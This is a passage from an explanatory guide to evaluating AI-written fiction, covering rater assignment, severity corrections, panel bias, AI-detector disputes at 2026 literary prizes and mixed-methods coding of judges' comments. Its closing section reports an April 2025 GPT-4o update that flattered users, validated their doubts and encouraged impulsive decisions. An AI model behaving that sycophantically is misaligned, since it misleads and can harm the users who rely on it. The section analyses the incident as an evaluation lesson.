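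Ten volunteers, also creative writing students, scored the stories. The researchers divided the stories into five groups of 13, each with one story from every model and one by a human, so that each rater had about 5,000 words to read instead of about 25,000. Two raters scored each group on ten criteria, for a total of up to 100 points. They did not know who had written each story, received all 13 at once and could revise earlier scores.

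Under this assignment, each of the 13 sources (the 12 models and the human writers) received exactly one score from each of the ten raters, so a strict rater lowered all the averages equally. Every rater also saw a wide range of quality, which gave them something to compare each story with. All the stories answered the same prompt, so no source had an easier task. Each story received two scores, which let the researchers measure agreement. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.48 for the separate criteria, and the two sets of total scores correlated at 0.58.

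Two ratings of a story can show that the raters disagree, but not which of them is unusual or whether readers in general are divided. If one rater gives the story 80 and the other 40, a third might agree with either, and the average of 60 may not match any reader's opinion. Comparing stories from different groups is also risky, because a different pair of raters scored each group and one pair may have been stricter.

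Each rater also read only one story per source. If a rater gave GPT-4's story a high score, the researchers couldn't tell whether the rater liked GPT-4's style or just that story. To separate the two, each rater would have to read at least two stories from each source, which would at least double the reading.

Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams had only ten ratings per source, and warned that this gave their test little power. GPT-4 averaged 80.2 points and the human writers 70.1, but the standard error of this difference, calculated from the published spreads, is about 6 points. They found no significant difference between the humans and any of the six best models. The other six models, all from early 2023 or before, scored significantly lower than the humans.

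They then repeated the test with the ten criteria counted separately, which gave 100 scores per source instead of ten. GPT-4 now scored significantly higher than the human writers (p = 0.00031). This result deserves much less confidence than its p-value suggests, because the 100 scores still came from ten people reading five stories, and a rater who enjoyed a story probably scored it higher on several criteria.

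Having only five stories per source limits the comparison's precision more than having only ten raters. With the invented variances from the editor's example, this design has a standard error of 0.58, and text variance accounts for more than half of the error variance. Unlimited raters for the same stories would reduce the standard error only to 0.45. Giving each of the ten raters a different story from every source would reduce it to 0.49 without any extra reading, but no story would then have a second rating. Neither change would show how the models handle other prompts, because all 65 stories answered the same one.

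## What does a panel correct, and what does it miss?

Averaging a panel's scores cancels much of the noise in individual judgements, and differences in strictness don't bias comparisons if every judge scores every text. When judges read different texts, researchers may have to correct for strictness before comparing two models. None of the usual corrections removes a preference that the whole panel shares.

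### Averages and standardised scores

In a plain average, a 7 from a lenient judge counts the same as a 7 from a harsh one. Suppose the editor's scores average 7, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and her deputy's average 5, with a standard deviation of 1. An 8 from the editor for one story is then fairly ordinary, while a 7 from the deputy for a different story is unusually high.

Standardising expresses each score relative to the judge's other scores:

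standardised score = (score − judge's average) / judge's standard deviation

The editor's story gets (8 − 7) / 1.5 = 0.67, and the deputy's gets (7 − 5) / 1 = 2, which puts the deputy's story ahead.

Standardising each judge's scores is fair only if both judges received stories of similar quality. If the editor reads only model A's stories and the deputy only model B's, both sets of standardised scores average zero, so the models tie even if one is much better. Dividing by the standard deviation can also mislead. If the deputy's stories were all about equally good, small differences between them would look as important as large differences between the editor's. Standardisation therefore works best when each judge has read many stories by every model.

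### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model estimates each judge's severity together with each text's quality. Michael Linacre published it in 1989 as an extension of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch's model of test results. The "facets" are the things that influence a score, usually the text, the criterion and the judge:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = B − D − C − F_k

P_k is the probability that the judge gives the text a score of k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the next score down. B is the quality of the text, D is the difficulty of the criterion, C is the severity of the judge, and F_k is how hard it is to move up from k − 1 to k. For yes-or-no tests of equal difficulty, where p is the probability of a pass, this simplifies to:

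ln(p / (1 − p)) = quality − severity

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a pass. It is zero when a pass and a fail are equally likely.

Suppose a lenient judge reads model A's stories and a harsh judge reads model B's. Both judges also read one shared batch of stories. The table gives the share of tests that each judge marked as passed.

| Stories | Judge | Tests passed | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
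| Shared batch | Lenient | 73% | 1.0 |
| Shared batch | Harsh | 27% | −1.0 |
| Model A | Lenient | 82% | 1.5 |
| Model B | Harsh | 62% | 0.5 |

On the shared batch, the judges differ by 2 in log-odds. Both scored the same stories, so the gap must come from severity. If we set the average severity at zero, the lenient judge has a severity of −1 and the harsh judge has a severity of 1. Model A's quality is then 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and model B's is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. A judge of average severity would pass A's stories on just over 60% of tests and B's on just over 80%, so the correction reverses the order of the models. With real data, software estimates all the qualities and severities at once by finding the values that make the observed scores most probable.

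Without the shared batch, model A's 82% could come from good stories or a lenient judge, and we couldn't calculate which. A few shared texts are enough to compare the judges' severity, but only roughly.

The Rasch model also assumes that a judge is equally severe with every text. If the harsh judge dislikes historical fiction and the shared batch is historical, but model B writes science fiction, the correction will give B credit it doesn't deserve. Software for the Rasch model can flag judges whose scores depart from its predictions, but the researcher still has to work out whether a flagged judge was careless or had unusual taste.

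### The Bradley–Terry model

Severity drops out when judges choose between two texts instead of scoring them. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model for combining such choices in 1952. It gives each competitor a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Here a, b and c are the strengths of models A, B and C. The editor preferred A to B in seven of ten pairs, so her best estimate of a / b is 7 / 3, or about 2.3. If a colleague compares B with C and prefers B in six of ten pairs, the estimate of b / c is 6 / 4, or 1.5. Multiplying the two ratios gives a / c = 3.5. The prediction is therefore that A would beat C in 3.5 / 4.5, or about 78%, of comparisons, although nobody has compared them.

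Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate. Seven wins in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 93%, so a / b could be between 0.5 and 14.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that strengths lie on a single scale. Suppose the magazine now compares A with C, and C wins six of ten. A has now beaten B, B has beaten C, and C has beaten A. Because each language model has been in 20 comparisons, Bradley–Terry ranks them by total wins, which are 11 for A, 10 for C and 9 for B. It puts A's chance of beating C at 53%, even though the judges preferred C. A cycle like this can arise by chance or because the judges disagree about what matters. The editor may have chosen A for its dialogue, while the judge who compared A with C cared more about plot.

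| Method | Handles differences in strictness when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Every judge scores every text, or equally many by each model | Lenient judges can favour a model when the work is unbalanced |
| Standardised scores | Judges receive texts of similar quality | Erases real differences between judges' sets |
| Many-facet Rasch | Shared texts connect the judges | Assumes each judge is equally severe with all texts |
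| Bradley–Terry | The same judge reads both texts in a pair | Forces all preferences onto one scale |

For the editor's small study, a balanced assignment and a plain average would be easier to check than either of the last two models. Those models become more useful when several judges have read overlapping but unequal sets.

### Scoring alone or discussing first

All of these methods start from separate verdicts. Many panels discuss the texts instead and settle on one score or one winner.

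Discussion can correct a misreading. Suppose three judges give a ghost story 7, 7 and 2, and the third hasn't noticed that the narrator is dead. A colleague points to the line that reveals it, and the third judge changes the 2 to a 7. Averaging the original scores would have kept part of the mistake. Discussion can also clear up confusion about the criteria, like that in the study by Zedelius and colleagues.

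But discussion can also spread one person's opinion. If the scores are 4, 4 and 7, and the judge who gave the 7 is an eloquent and well-known novelist, the other two may move to 6 without learning anything new about the story. The average rises from 5 to 6.3, and the standard deviation falls from 1.7 to 0.6. The panel looks more certain, but its result is now close to a single evaluator's judgement.

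The studies discussed so far offer little evidence on which effect is stronger. The three experts who scored news summaries twice agreed much more closely after seeing each other's scores, but they may have corrected careless mistakes, deferred to the majority, or both. The study had no comparison group that scored the same texts twice without contact.

Agreement calculated after judges have discussed the texts doesn't show how reliable they are. The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that judges' errors are independent, and they no longer are once the judges have persuaded each other. If the panel records only one consensus score per text, nobody can calculate agreement.

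A panel can keep most of the benefit of discussion by having everyone score alone first and saving those scores. The judges then discuss only the texts on which they differ widely, and anyone who changes a score writes down the reason. A judge who writes "I missed the line about the funeral" has corrected an oversight, while one who writes "the others convinced me that it was moving" may have deferred to the group. New judges who took no part in the discussion can then score the same texts. If the discussion removed errors, their scores should match the revised averages better than the original ones.

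Adjudication is a cheaper alternative in which a third judge reads only the texts on which the first two disagree. The result depends on how the panel combines the scores. If the first two judges give 3 and 7 and the third gives 6, the average of all three is 5.3. Some panels would instead discard the 3, because it is furthest from the third judge's score, and average the other two to get 6.5, which removes the dissent from the result. The third judge also never reads texts on which the first two agreed by accident.

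### Choosing judges who agree

Researchers can also raise agreement before combining any scores, by training judges or by keeping those who agree with the others. *RAVEL* did both. The two scores for each text had a kappa of 0.71 and a correlation of 0.87. The five judges who had agreed most with the others later re-checked the data for release.

These figures are high for judgements of writing, probably for several reasons. All the judges had trained on written guidelines. For the gap-filling task, these set a reference passage at 4 points out of 5, which gave everyone the same starting point. The texts included essays and functional writing such as contracts as well as fiction, and the models that wrote them probably varied widely in ability. The 0.71 is therefore a poor guide to how closely two novelists would agree about two good stories.

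Choosing judges by agreement raises consistency in two ways. It removes careless judges, whose scores match nobody's, and it removes careful judges with minority tastes. To see how strong the second effect can be, suppose a panel has 24 judges who care most about plot and 12 who care most about style, all equally careful. Scores correlate at 0.6 between two judges with the same taste and at 0.2 between two with different tastes.

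In a panel of 24 plot judges and 12 style judges, where scores correlate at 0.6 within each group and 0.2 between groups, a plot judge's average correlation with the other 35 judges is about 0.46, and a style judge's is about 0.33. The five judges who agree most with the others will therefore all be plot judges. The average correlation between two judges rises from 0.42 in the full panel to 0.60 among those five, because the style judges, a third of the panel, have been excluded and not because anyone is judging more carefully. If the five then re-check the others' scores, they may treat a high score for a stylish story with little plot as an error.

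It isn't known how far this happened in *RAVEL*. A re-check may mostly have caught slips, such as scores entered for the wrong text. A safer filter would test whether each judge gives similar scores on a second reading, as careful judges tend to do whatever their taste. Trap texts, like the scrambled story in *SRS-Stories*, are another way to detect inattentive judges without penalising minority opinions.

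Training raises the same problem. In its guidelines for a related task, choosing the best of four texts, *RAVEL* told people to focus on "the objective quality of the writing, not on personal preferences". That is sensible advice for checking whether a contract has the right clauses, but judges of a short story have to guess which of their reactions count as objective, and they may fall back on what they expect their colleagues to say. For a similar reason, the Consensual Assessment Technique forbids training judges to agree.

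### Bias that judges share

A panel's average can't cancel an error that all its members make. Suppose a judge's score for a story is the sum of the story's quality, a bias that the whole panel shares and the judge's own error. The shared bias might be a fondness for lyrical similes, which lifts some stories more than others. If the three parts are unrelated, the variance of the average score of k judges is:

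variance of average = quality variance + shared-bias variance + own-error variance / k

Only the own-error variance shrinks as the panel grows. If the quality variance is 1, the shared-bias variance is 0.3 and the own-error variance is 0.7, the average of ten judges has a variance of 1 + 0.3 + 0.07 = 1.37, and quality accounts for 73% of it.

The panel's reliability would look much better than that. Agreement statistics count everything the judges share, including the bias, as a property of the stories, so the reliability of the average is 1.3 / 1.37, or 0.95. With 100 judges, reliability would be above 0.99, but quality would still account for only 77% of the variance, and nearly all the rest would come from the judges' shared fondness for similes.

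Researchers cannot detect this with any statistic computed from the panel's own scores. They need a second group of judges with a different background and must report that group's scores separately.

### Prize-winning stories and AI detectors

Several disputes in 2026 drew attention to what literary prize panels can and can't do. In each of the three below, critics accused a prize-winning author of using AI, detection software supplied some of the evidence, and the author denied it.

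The Commonwealth Short Story Prize had 7,806 entries in 2026. The Free Press reported that a team of readers and then five judges, chaired by the novelist Louise Doughty, cut these to 200, then 25, then five regional winners. The judging was anonymous, according to the Commonwealth Foundation's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) page. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. The judges praised its "voice of restraint and quiet authority", according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*.

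The literary magazine Granta published the winning stories on 12 May, and accusations followed within days. Innocent Chizaram Ilo, a former regional winner, describes in *Everyone is an AI Cop Now* (2026) how the critic Chimezie Chike and others called Nazir's story badly written and AI-generated. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies AI, ran it through the detector Pangram, which labelled it entirely AI-written. Nazir denied using AI and said the story came from childhood memories.

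The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, then reviewed the winning stories. It declined to use AI detectors, citing concerns about consent and ownership. Its director-general, Razmi Farook (2026), described interviews with the winners and an examination of their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*. On 22 June she announced that the Foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". Nazir became the overall winner on 30 June (Scroll.in, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026). *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (Repeating Islands, 2026) reports that Doughty called his story original, poetic and deeply moving, and that Granta ended its partnership with the prize.

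The Caine Prize for African Writing faced a similar accusation in October. The Atlantic reported that Pangram had classified Simbarashe Kundizeza's winning story, "The Blue Fighter", as AI-generated except for an excerpt from another author's poem. According to ABC News' *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (2026), Kundizeza told the Associated Press that the story drew on his family's life and suggested that detection technology was biased. The organisers interviewed him, the judges and the magazine that had first published the story. An independent forensic investigator analysed the metadata of his drafts, which the organisers said represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. On 11 November, a statement on the Caine Prize's *Press* page said that the review had found no evidence of generative AI and that the award stood. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of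 AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) quotes Kundizeza as saying he was "relieved".

In France, an anonymous account on X accused Thélyson Orélien of having AI write almost all of his novel *C'était ça ou mourir*, as Bock (2026) recounts in *Thélyson Orélien, de "phénomène littéraire" à polémique sur l'IA*. The novel had won the Prix Fnac. Detectors gave contradictory results, and both of his publishers stood by him, according to 24matins' *Prix Fnac 2026* (2026). The Académie Goncourt still dropped the book from its own prize selection. RTL's *Un roman écrit avec l'IA ?* (2026) describes this as a precaution to protect the prize's reputation, which is different from a finding that AI wrote the novel.

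### Accusation and proof

A detector's result can justify an inquiry, but it doesn't prove who wrote a story. The Week reports that Pangram claims 99% accuracy. If this meant that it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written stories, it would flag about 78 innocent writers in a prize with 7,806 human-written entries. The rate could be higher for people who write "non-standard" English. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, objects that detectors are unreliable and biased against these writers, which is a serious concern for prizes with entrants from dozens of countries.

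Drafts and time stamps are more direct evidence of how a story was written, although they can't rule out every use of AI. Nazir's and Kundizeza's organisers examined such evidence and cleared both writers. Orélien lost a place on a prize list because of suspicion alone.

### What the disputes show about judging quality

The judges' job was to choose the best story, not to identify its author. If a machine had written "The Serpent in the Grove", the judges would have failed to detect this, but they wouldn't necessarily have overrated the prose. In experiments by Chakrabarty and colleagues, MFA-trained readers preferred a fine-tuned model's passages when they didn't know who had written them. The Foundation's review cleared Nazir of using AI, but evidence about authorship, such as time-stamped drafts, doesn't show whether his story was well written or the best of 7,806.

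The judges and the critics disagreed about quality, but their disagreement is hard to interpret. The judges read the story without the author's name and before any accusation. Many critics read it after others had called it AI-generated, which can lower a reader's opinion. People who disliked the story also had more reason to post about it than people who enjoyed it, so the posts can't be treated as a second panel. Sales are no better a measure of quality. According to RTL's *Si le livre est bon, on s'en fout* (2026), Orélien's novel sold nearly 65,000 copies in six weeks, with sales peaking after the accusations, but some people probably bought it out of curiosity about the dispute.

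Farook defended the Commonwealth judging partly by noting that at least seven people had read each winning story. Seven readers protect against one person's carelessness or eccentricity much better than one reader does. But they didn't give seven independent verdicts, because the early readers decided which stories the judges would see, and the judges chose the winners collectively. A story that half the early readers loved and half disliked may never have reached the panel.

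The seven could also share a taste. Kejera's essay discusses the charge that such fiction follows "a postcolonial formula". The dispute doesn't establish that the prize's readers and judges favoured a formula, but if they did, adding more people with the same background would make the result more consistent without making it fairer to other kinds of story. A better test would be to give readers from outside the prize, who hadn't followed the news, the winning story mixed in with others from the shortlist, all without names.

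The Caine Prize will give its judges guidance on assessing and raising concerns about AI use, so it is important to keep those concerns separate from judgments of quality. A judge who suspects AI on the first page may mark the story down for its prose without realizing that the suspicion influenced the mark. Prizes could have judges submit their verdicts on quality before recording any suspicion, then have someone else investigate.

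### What a panel should publish

An average, or the name of a winner, hides most of what a panel has learned. Suppose five judges each score stories by A and B, and A leads by 0.4 points on average. The lead means something different when the individual scores are known:

| Judge | A's average lead over B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.1 |
| All five | 0.4 |
| Without judge 1 | 0.125 |

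Most of A's lead comes from Judge 1, who may have seen something the others missed or may simply like A's style. Anyone who relies on the 0.4 should know that the other four judges saw little difference between the models.

Researchers should therefore publish every judge's score for every text, with codes instead of names, and give the standard deviation beside each mean. If the judges discussed the texts, the researchers should include the scores from before and after the discussion. They should also mark any judges they excluded or asked to re-check others' work, and include the original scores. Others can then standardise the scores, fit a Rasch model or leave out one judge at a time to check whether the result holds.

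## How are written comments combined with scores?

In a mixed design, researchers collect and analyse both written comments and scores. If a panel's scores put model A 0.4 points ahead of model B, for example, B's developer won't know what to change unless the comments describe what is wrong with B's stories.

### What a close reading supplies

A judge who reads a story closely can name a fault and quote the passage, so others can check it. The judge can also notice something the rubric leaves out. Suppose the magazine editor finds that B's narrators describe a house fire and a breakfast in the same calm tone. Scores from a rubric with no question about tone would not have revealed this.

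Whether model A's stories are better than model B's depends on how a reader weighs many qualities, so a ranking needs support from several judges. A single quotation can be enough to show that a story has a fault. If one judge points out that a character dies on the second page and pours tea on the fifth, and the story doesn't explain it, anyone can confirm the mistake by checking those pages, even if nine other judges missed it. Clichés are harder to confirm, because a reader who calls a simile a cliché is relying on having seen it before, although a colleague could search for it in other stories.

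The editor's notes are much weaker evidence of how common a fault is. If she finds contradictions in three of twenty stories, the model's true rate could be from about 3% to 38%. Her notes also don't show how much the fault matters, because readers may love a story despite it.

A single evaluator who reads twenty of a model's stories can still find many of its common faults. A fault that affects a tenth of the model's stories has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of appearing at least once among the twenty, though she has to notice it. A fault that affects one story in a hundred has only an 18% chance.

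### Three mixed designs

*Practical Guide to Achieve Rigor and Data Integration in Mixed Methods Research* (Lorenzini, Osorio-Galeano and colleagues, 2024) describes three basic designs that differ mainly in the order of the work.

In an exploratory sequential design, researchers collect comments before scores. Editors read a sample of stories and comment on whatever they notice. Researchers group the comments, turn the main groups into criteria, and have a panel score new stories on those criteria. *How to … do mixed‐methods research* gives an example from medicine. Researchers interviewed 27 people about prescribing by hospital pharmacists, then used the themes to write a survey for 274 people. The design's weakness is that the panel can measure only what the editors noticed.

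In an explanatory sequential design, the panel scores every story, and the researchers then ask for comments on the surprising results. Sathya and colleagues, for example, found that readers often disagreed widely about stories with middling averages, but the researchers had collected only scores. A follow-up could have asked readers who gave a story a 2, and others who gave it a 7, to explain their scores. It is best to ask soon after scoring, because a judge who no longer remembers the story well may invent a plausible reason.

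In a convergent design, judges give scores and comments in the same period, and the researchers analyse the two separately before comparing them. Separate analysis is important because someone who already knows which text scored higher may read an ambiguous comment as praise for it. The researchers can then compare the results in a joint display, a table that shows the scores and comments side by side.

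Many studies that collect both quantitative and qualitative evidence don't explain how the two fit together. *Use of mixed methods research in intervention studies* reviewed 34 studies of programmes meant to interest young people in science and technology. Only four explained their mixed design in detail, and one of those mislabelled it. The same problem could easily arise in an evaluation of fiction if researchers print average scores followed by a few lively quotations, because readers couldn't tell whether the quotations were typical.

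### Codes and codebooks

Researchers have to sort written comments before they can count them. In thematic coding, they attach a short label, called a code, to each remark and group related codes into themes. A codebook lists the codes with definitions and examples. In double coding, two people code the same comments separately and compare results.

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) used these methods to find out what people mean by "slop", a term for low-quality text that seems to come from AI. They asked 19 people with expertise in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define the term. They added codes until further answers produced no new ones, and merged codes that overlapped, such as vagueness and low information density. Nine of the 19 answers mentioned relevance, and seven mentioned factual accuracy.

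Five copy-editors then tested the codebook on ten news articles and ten short answers to search queries. When they met to compare results, they mostly disagreed about terms and labelling habits, not about which passages were bad. For example, they had to settle whether "fluency" meant natural language or correct grammar.

Three of the copy-editors then marked a larger set of texts. For each pair of editors, 64% to 80% of the passages one marked overlapped with passages the other marked. Some of this overlap is due to chance, since people who mark many passages will sometimes mark the same ones. But the editors agreed no better than chance on whether a whole text was slop, with kappas from −0.12 to 0.11. Experts can therefore object to many of the same sentences and still disagree about the whole text. The texts were news articles and factual answers, so the figures may not carry over to fiction.

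### Should coders agree?

Qualitative researchers disagree about whether two coders should reach the same result. Supporters of agreement argue that if two people with the same codebook sort the same comments differently, any count based on one person's sorting is unreliable. They therefore calculate kappa, discuss the mismatches, improve the definitions and try again.

Some researchers reject agreement between coders as a test of quality in interpretive work. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who published an influential guide to thematic analysis in 2006, argue that themes come from a researcher's engagement with the material, so a second researcher may find a different but equally defensible pattern. High agreement may show only that the coders had the same training or that the codes were too simple to allow for disagreement.

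The two sides are partly talking about different uses of coding. If researchers report that 30 of 80 comments complained about endings, another coder should get roughly the same number. If they interpret why editors dislike those endings, readers can judge the interpretation from the quotations and the argument, and a second coder is more useful for criticizing it than for checking the count.

By the first standard, the slop codes need more work. Even after three rounds of guided discussion, the kappas for the seven codes were between 0.01 and 0.18. Gwet's AC1 was higher, from 0.15 to 0.75, and Shaib and colleagues prefer it because the copy-editors used the codes at different rates. The two coefficients differ so much that relying on one copy-editor's counts would be unwise.

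### From free notes to a criterion

Suppose the editor and three colleagues read the twenty stories by A and B and write free notes. Several of the notes seem to be about the same thing:

- "The last paragraph tells us what Mara has learned."
- "Cut the final two sentences. We had understood."
- "Grandmother delivers the moral."

Two people code the notes separately, and both group these three together. They name the code "the ending explains the moral" and define it as a final paragraph that states the story's lesson. An image or action that only suggests the lesson doesn't count.

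The team then has to turn the code into a question, such as "In the last paragraph, does the narrator or a character state the lesson of the story?" This is better than "Is the ending too explicit?", because "too" depends on each judge's taste. The team tries the question on ten spare stories and finds that judges disagree about a character who states the lesson as a joke, so it adds a rule that jokes count.

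Two new judges apply the question to 40 new stories by each model, without knowing which model wrote which story. The team wrote the question to fit the old stories, and the editors already expect B to do worse, so both the stories and the judges need to be new. The results below are invented.

| | Number of stories |
|---|---|
| Both judges answer yes | 30 |
| Both answer no | 38 |
| Only the first answers yes | 6 |
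| Only the second answers yes | 6 |

The judges agree on 68 of the 80 stories, or 85%. Each answers yes for 36 stories, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.45² + 0.55², or about 0.505, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.70. If each judge's 36 stories are 10 by A and 26 by B, the rates of yes answers are 25% for A and 65% for B. This turns the editors' remark into a measured gap of 40 percentage points between the models, though the true gap is probably between 20 and 60.

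It isn't yet evidence that B's endings are worse. To test that, the magazine could cut the explanatory sentences from some of B's stories and ask other readers which version they prefer, without telling them what changed.

Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question on a much larger scale in *StoryScope*. A language model checked 61,608 stories for a narrator who comments explicitly on the themes. Human authors wrote one story for each of 10,272 prompts, and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, wrote the rest. The model found such a narrator in 77% of the AI stories and 52% of the human ones. People who checked 240 of its answers agreed closely with them (average kappa 0.84). But the study asked 304 questions about each story, so this check provides little evidence of how accurately the model answered any one of them.

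A yes does not always indicate a fault, since 52% of the human stories, which came from published books, also had a narrator who commented on the themes. In a collection with equal numbers of human and AI stories, about 60% of the yes answers would be for AI stories. The feature is more common in AI fiction, but it is poor evidence that a particular story is bad or that a machine wrote it. Critics of AI fiction still complain about this commentary, and *CraftAlign* (2026) lists over-explanation and stereotyped endings among the reasons that AI stories feel formulaic.

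### A list of faults from writers' edits

An editor's corrections are also comments, because they show exactly where the fault is and what the editor would have written instead. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024) used edits to build a list of faults in AI prose.

Eight writers with MFA training each edited 25 paragraphs and labelled every change in their own words. They made about 1,600 edits and used 50 different labels. Two of the researchers grouped the labels separately and then discussed the groups. One writer's "Show don't tell" ended up with another's "Unnecessary because implied", for example. The researchers kept a group only if at least four of the eight writers had contributed to it, which left seven faults:

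- clichés
- unnecessary exposition
- purple prose
- poor sentence structure
- lack of specific detail
- awkward wording
- inconsistent tenses

The four-writer rule keeps one writer's personal dislikes off the list, but it would also exclude a real fault that only one writer noticed.

In the next stage, 18 writers edited 1,057 paragraphs by three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. They made 8,035 edits, labeling ten "Other" and the rest with one of the seven faults. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%, although the prompt had told the models to avoid clichés. The proportions were similar across the three models.

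These percentages depend on the editors as well as the models. When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others 6.0 and 6.3, and the overlap between the passages they changed was 0.57. All three objected to a description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", but two called it a cliché and the third called it unnecessary exposition.

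After editing a paragraph, the writers scored both the original and their edited version from 1 to 10, which makes it possible to compare how common a fault was with how much it seemed to matter. Original paragraphs with higher scores needed fewer edits for clichés and awkward wording, but about as many for unnecessary exposition and missing detail. Unnecessary exposition was therefore a frequent complaint that seems to have had little effect on the writers' overall opinion.

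The list leaves out faults in plots and endings because the paragraphs averaged only 205 words. The writers also weren't given any human-written paragraphs to edit, and professional editors would surely have changed those too, so the list doesn't show which faults are peculiar to AI. It is still a good guide to what annoyed trained writers in the prose of 2024 models.

### NarrativeLoom: many users and four experts

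*NarrativeLoom* (Ma, Zha and colleagues, 2026) combined a user study with expert scores and interviews to evaluate a writing tool of the same name. In the tool, ten versions of GPT-4o, each instructed to specialise in a genre such as mystery or romance, propose the next part of a story. The user picks a proposal and can edit it. Fifty people wrote one story with the tool and another with an ordinary chatbot based on the same model, then rated both systems.

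Users rated NarrativeLoom significantly higher on only one of six measures, the diversity of its suggestions (4.08 out of 5 against 3.66). The researchers excluded people who completed fewer than two story sections with NarrativeLoom, which may have removed some who disliked it.

Four experts, who worked in film or journalism, then read stories from 20 of the users without knowing which system had produced them. Two of the experts read ten pairs of stories, and the other two read the remaining ten. Each expert applied the TTCW, gave a brief reason for each answer, and chose the better story in each pair. They chose NarrativeLoom's story 38 times out of 40, so the two experts who read the same pair disagreed on at most two of the 20 pairs. On average, NarrativeLoom's stories passed 9.7 of the 14 tests and the chatbot's passed 5.0. The researchers interviewed the experts afterwards.

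The table is a joint display of some of the results, with NarrativeLoom's figure first.

| Quality | Measurement | Experts' comments | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene or summary | Dialogue made up 30% and 16% of the text | The chatbot was "a bit like an instruction manual" | They agree |
| Originality, according to experts | 1.07 and 0.38 of 3 tests passed | The chatbot's stories were "kind of predictable" | They agree on the order, but both scores are low |
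| Novelty, according to users | 4.20 and 3.94 out of 5, not a significant difference | As above | Experts saw a clearer difference than users |

The comments alone would give too favourable an impression of NarrativeLoom's originality. The experts praised its surprises, but they were comparing it with a dull chatbot, and its stories still failed about two-thirds of the originality tests. The experts also commented that the chatbot's stories were more like summaries than scenes, a problem that a developer could try to fix but would not have learned about from the scores.

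Neither the scores nor the written comments resolve the main doubt about the result, which is that the experts may partly have been rewarding length. NarrativeLoom's stories averaged about 3,800 words and the chatbot's about 1,900, and a longer story has more room for dialogue, settings and character development. Comparing stories of equal length would show how much of NarrativeLoom's advantage remains.

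The users and experts don't necessarily contradict each other, because the users rated the experience of writing with each system, including their own contribution, while the experts read other people's finished stories.

### Fabula: criteria that writers questioned

In *Fabula*, Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026) describe a tool from Google DeepMind that displays a script alongside a detailed plan of its scenes. They consulted 42 experts, mostly from theatre, film and television. Eighteen gave one-hour interviews, and 25, including one of the interviewees, attended three-hour sessions in which they used the tool, completed a survey and joined a group discussion. Two of the researchers coded the interview transcripts.

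The developers had been improving Fabula with an automatic score, for which a language model rated each story on 63 guidelines from writing manuals and the TTCW. The score had a correlation of 0.83 with human judges' overall preferences. But one producer looked for stories that went in "an unexpected direction", and two other experts asked for an "absurdity dial" or more non sequiturs. Several of the guidelines reward consistency, so the researchers concluded that the score might filter out the oddities that experienced writers use as starting points.

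This is a plausible concern, but the study didn't test it. The guidelines also call for a "fresh and original twist", so the score rewarded some kinds of surprise. The developers could test the concern by asking writers which drafts they would most like to develop and checking whether the score ranks those drafts low.

Comments also helped explain the survey ratings. Novices and people from film gave Fabula the highest ratings for supporting creative work, and theatre makers gave the lowest. In the discussions, writers complained that Fabula kept returning to screenplay format when they asked for a stage play. One playwright objected to planning what the audience should feel, because contemporary theatre often leaves a play open to many interpretations. The developers then added separate formats for stage plays and novels. The survey had only 25 people, so the differences between professions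 could be due to chance, but the formatting problem is easy to check and was worth fixing regardless.

### When a few impressions conflict with the numbers

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a well-known case of expert impressions conflicting with test results, though it concerned a model's behaviour towards users rather than creative writing. An update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025, made the model too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

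Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The testers' impressions deserved more weight than so few opinions normally would, because the favourable results didn't contradict them. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so good results on its other tests had little bearing on the problem. The user trial measured whether people liked the model, and people can like a model that flatters them. A larger trial would have measured that preference more precisely without revealing the harm. Before favouring a large set of scores over a few comments, researchers should check that the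 scores measure what the comments describe.

The episode doesn't show that such impressions are usually right. OpenAI wrote about this release because it went wrong, and doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. No tester had explicitly flagged the actual problem, sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The AI newsletter Interconnects warns that people who test models can talk themselves into thinking that a model is good or bad, and that relying on qualitative judgements "feels risky".

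Vague impressions in written comments are better used to start an investigation than to settle a decision. If two of five judges write that B's stories feel hollow, although B leads on every score, the magazine can ask them to mark the passages that felt hollow. If they mark similar passages, it can write a question about those passages and have new judges apply it to new stories. If they can't point to any passages, their impression may still be right, but nobody else can check it.

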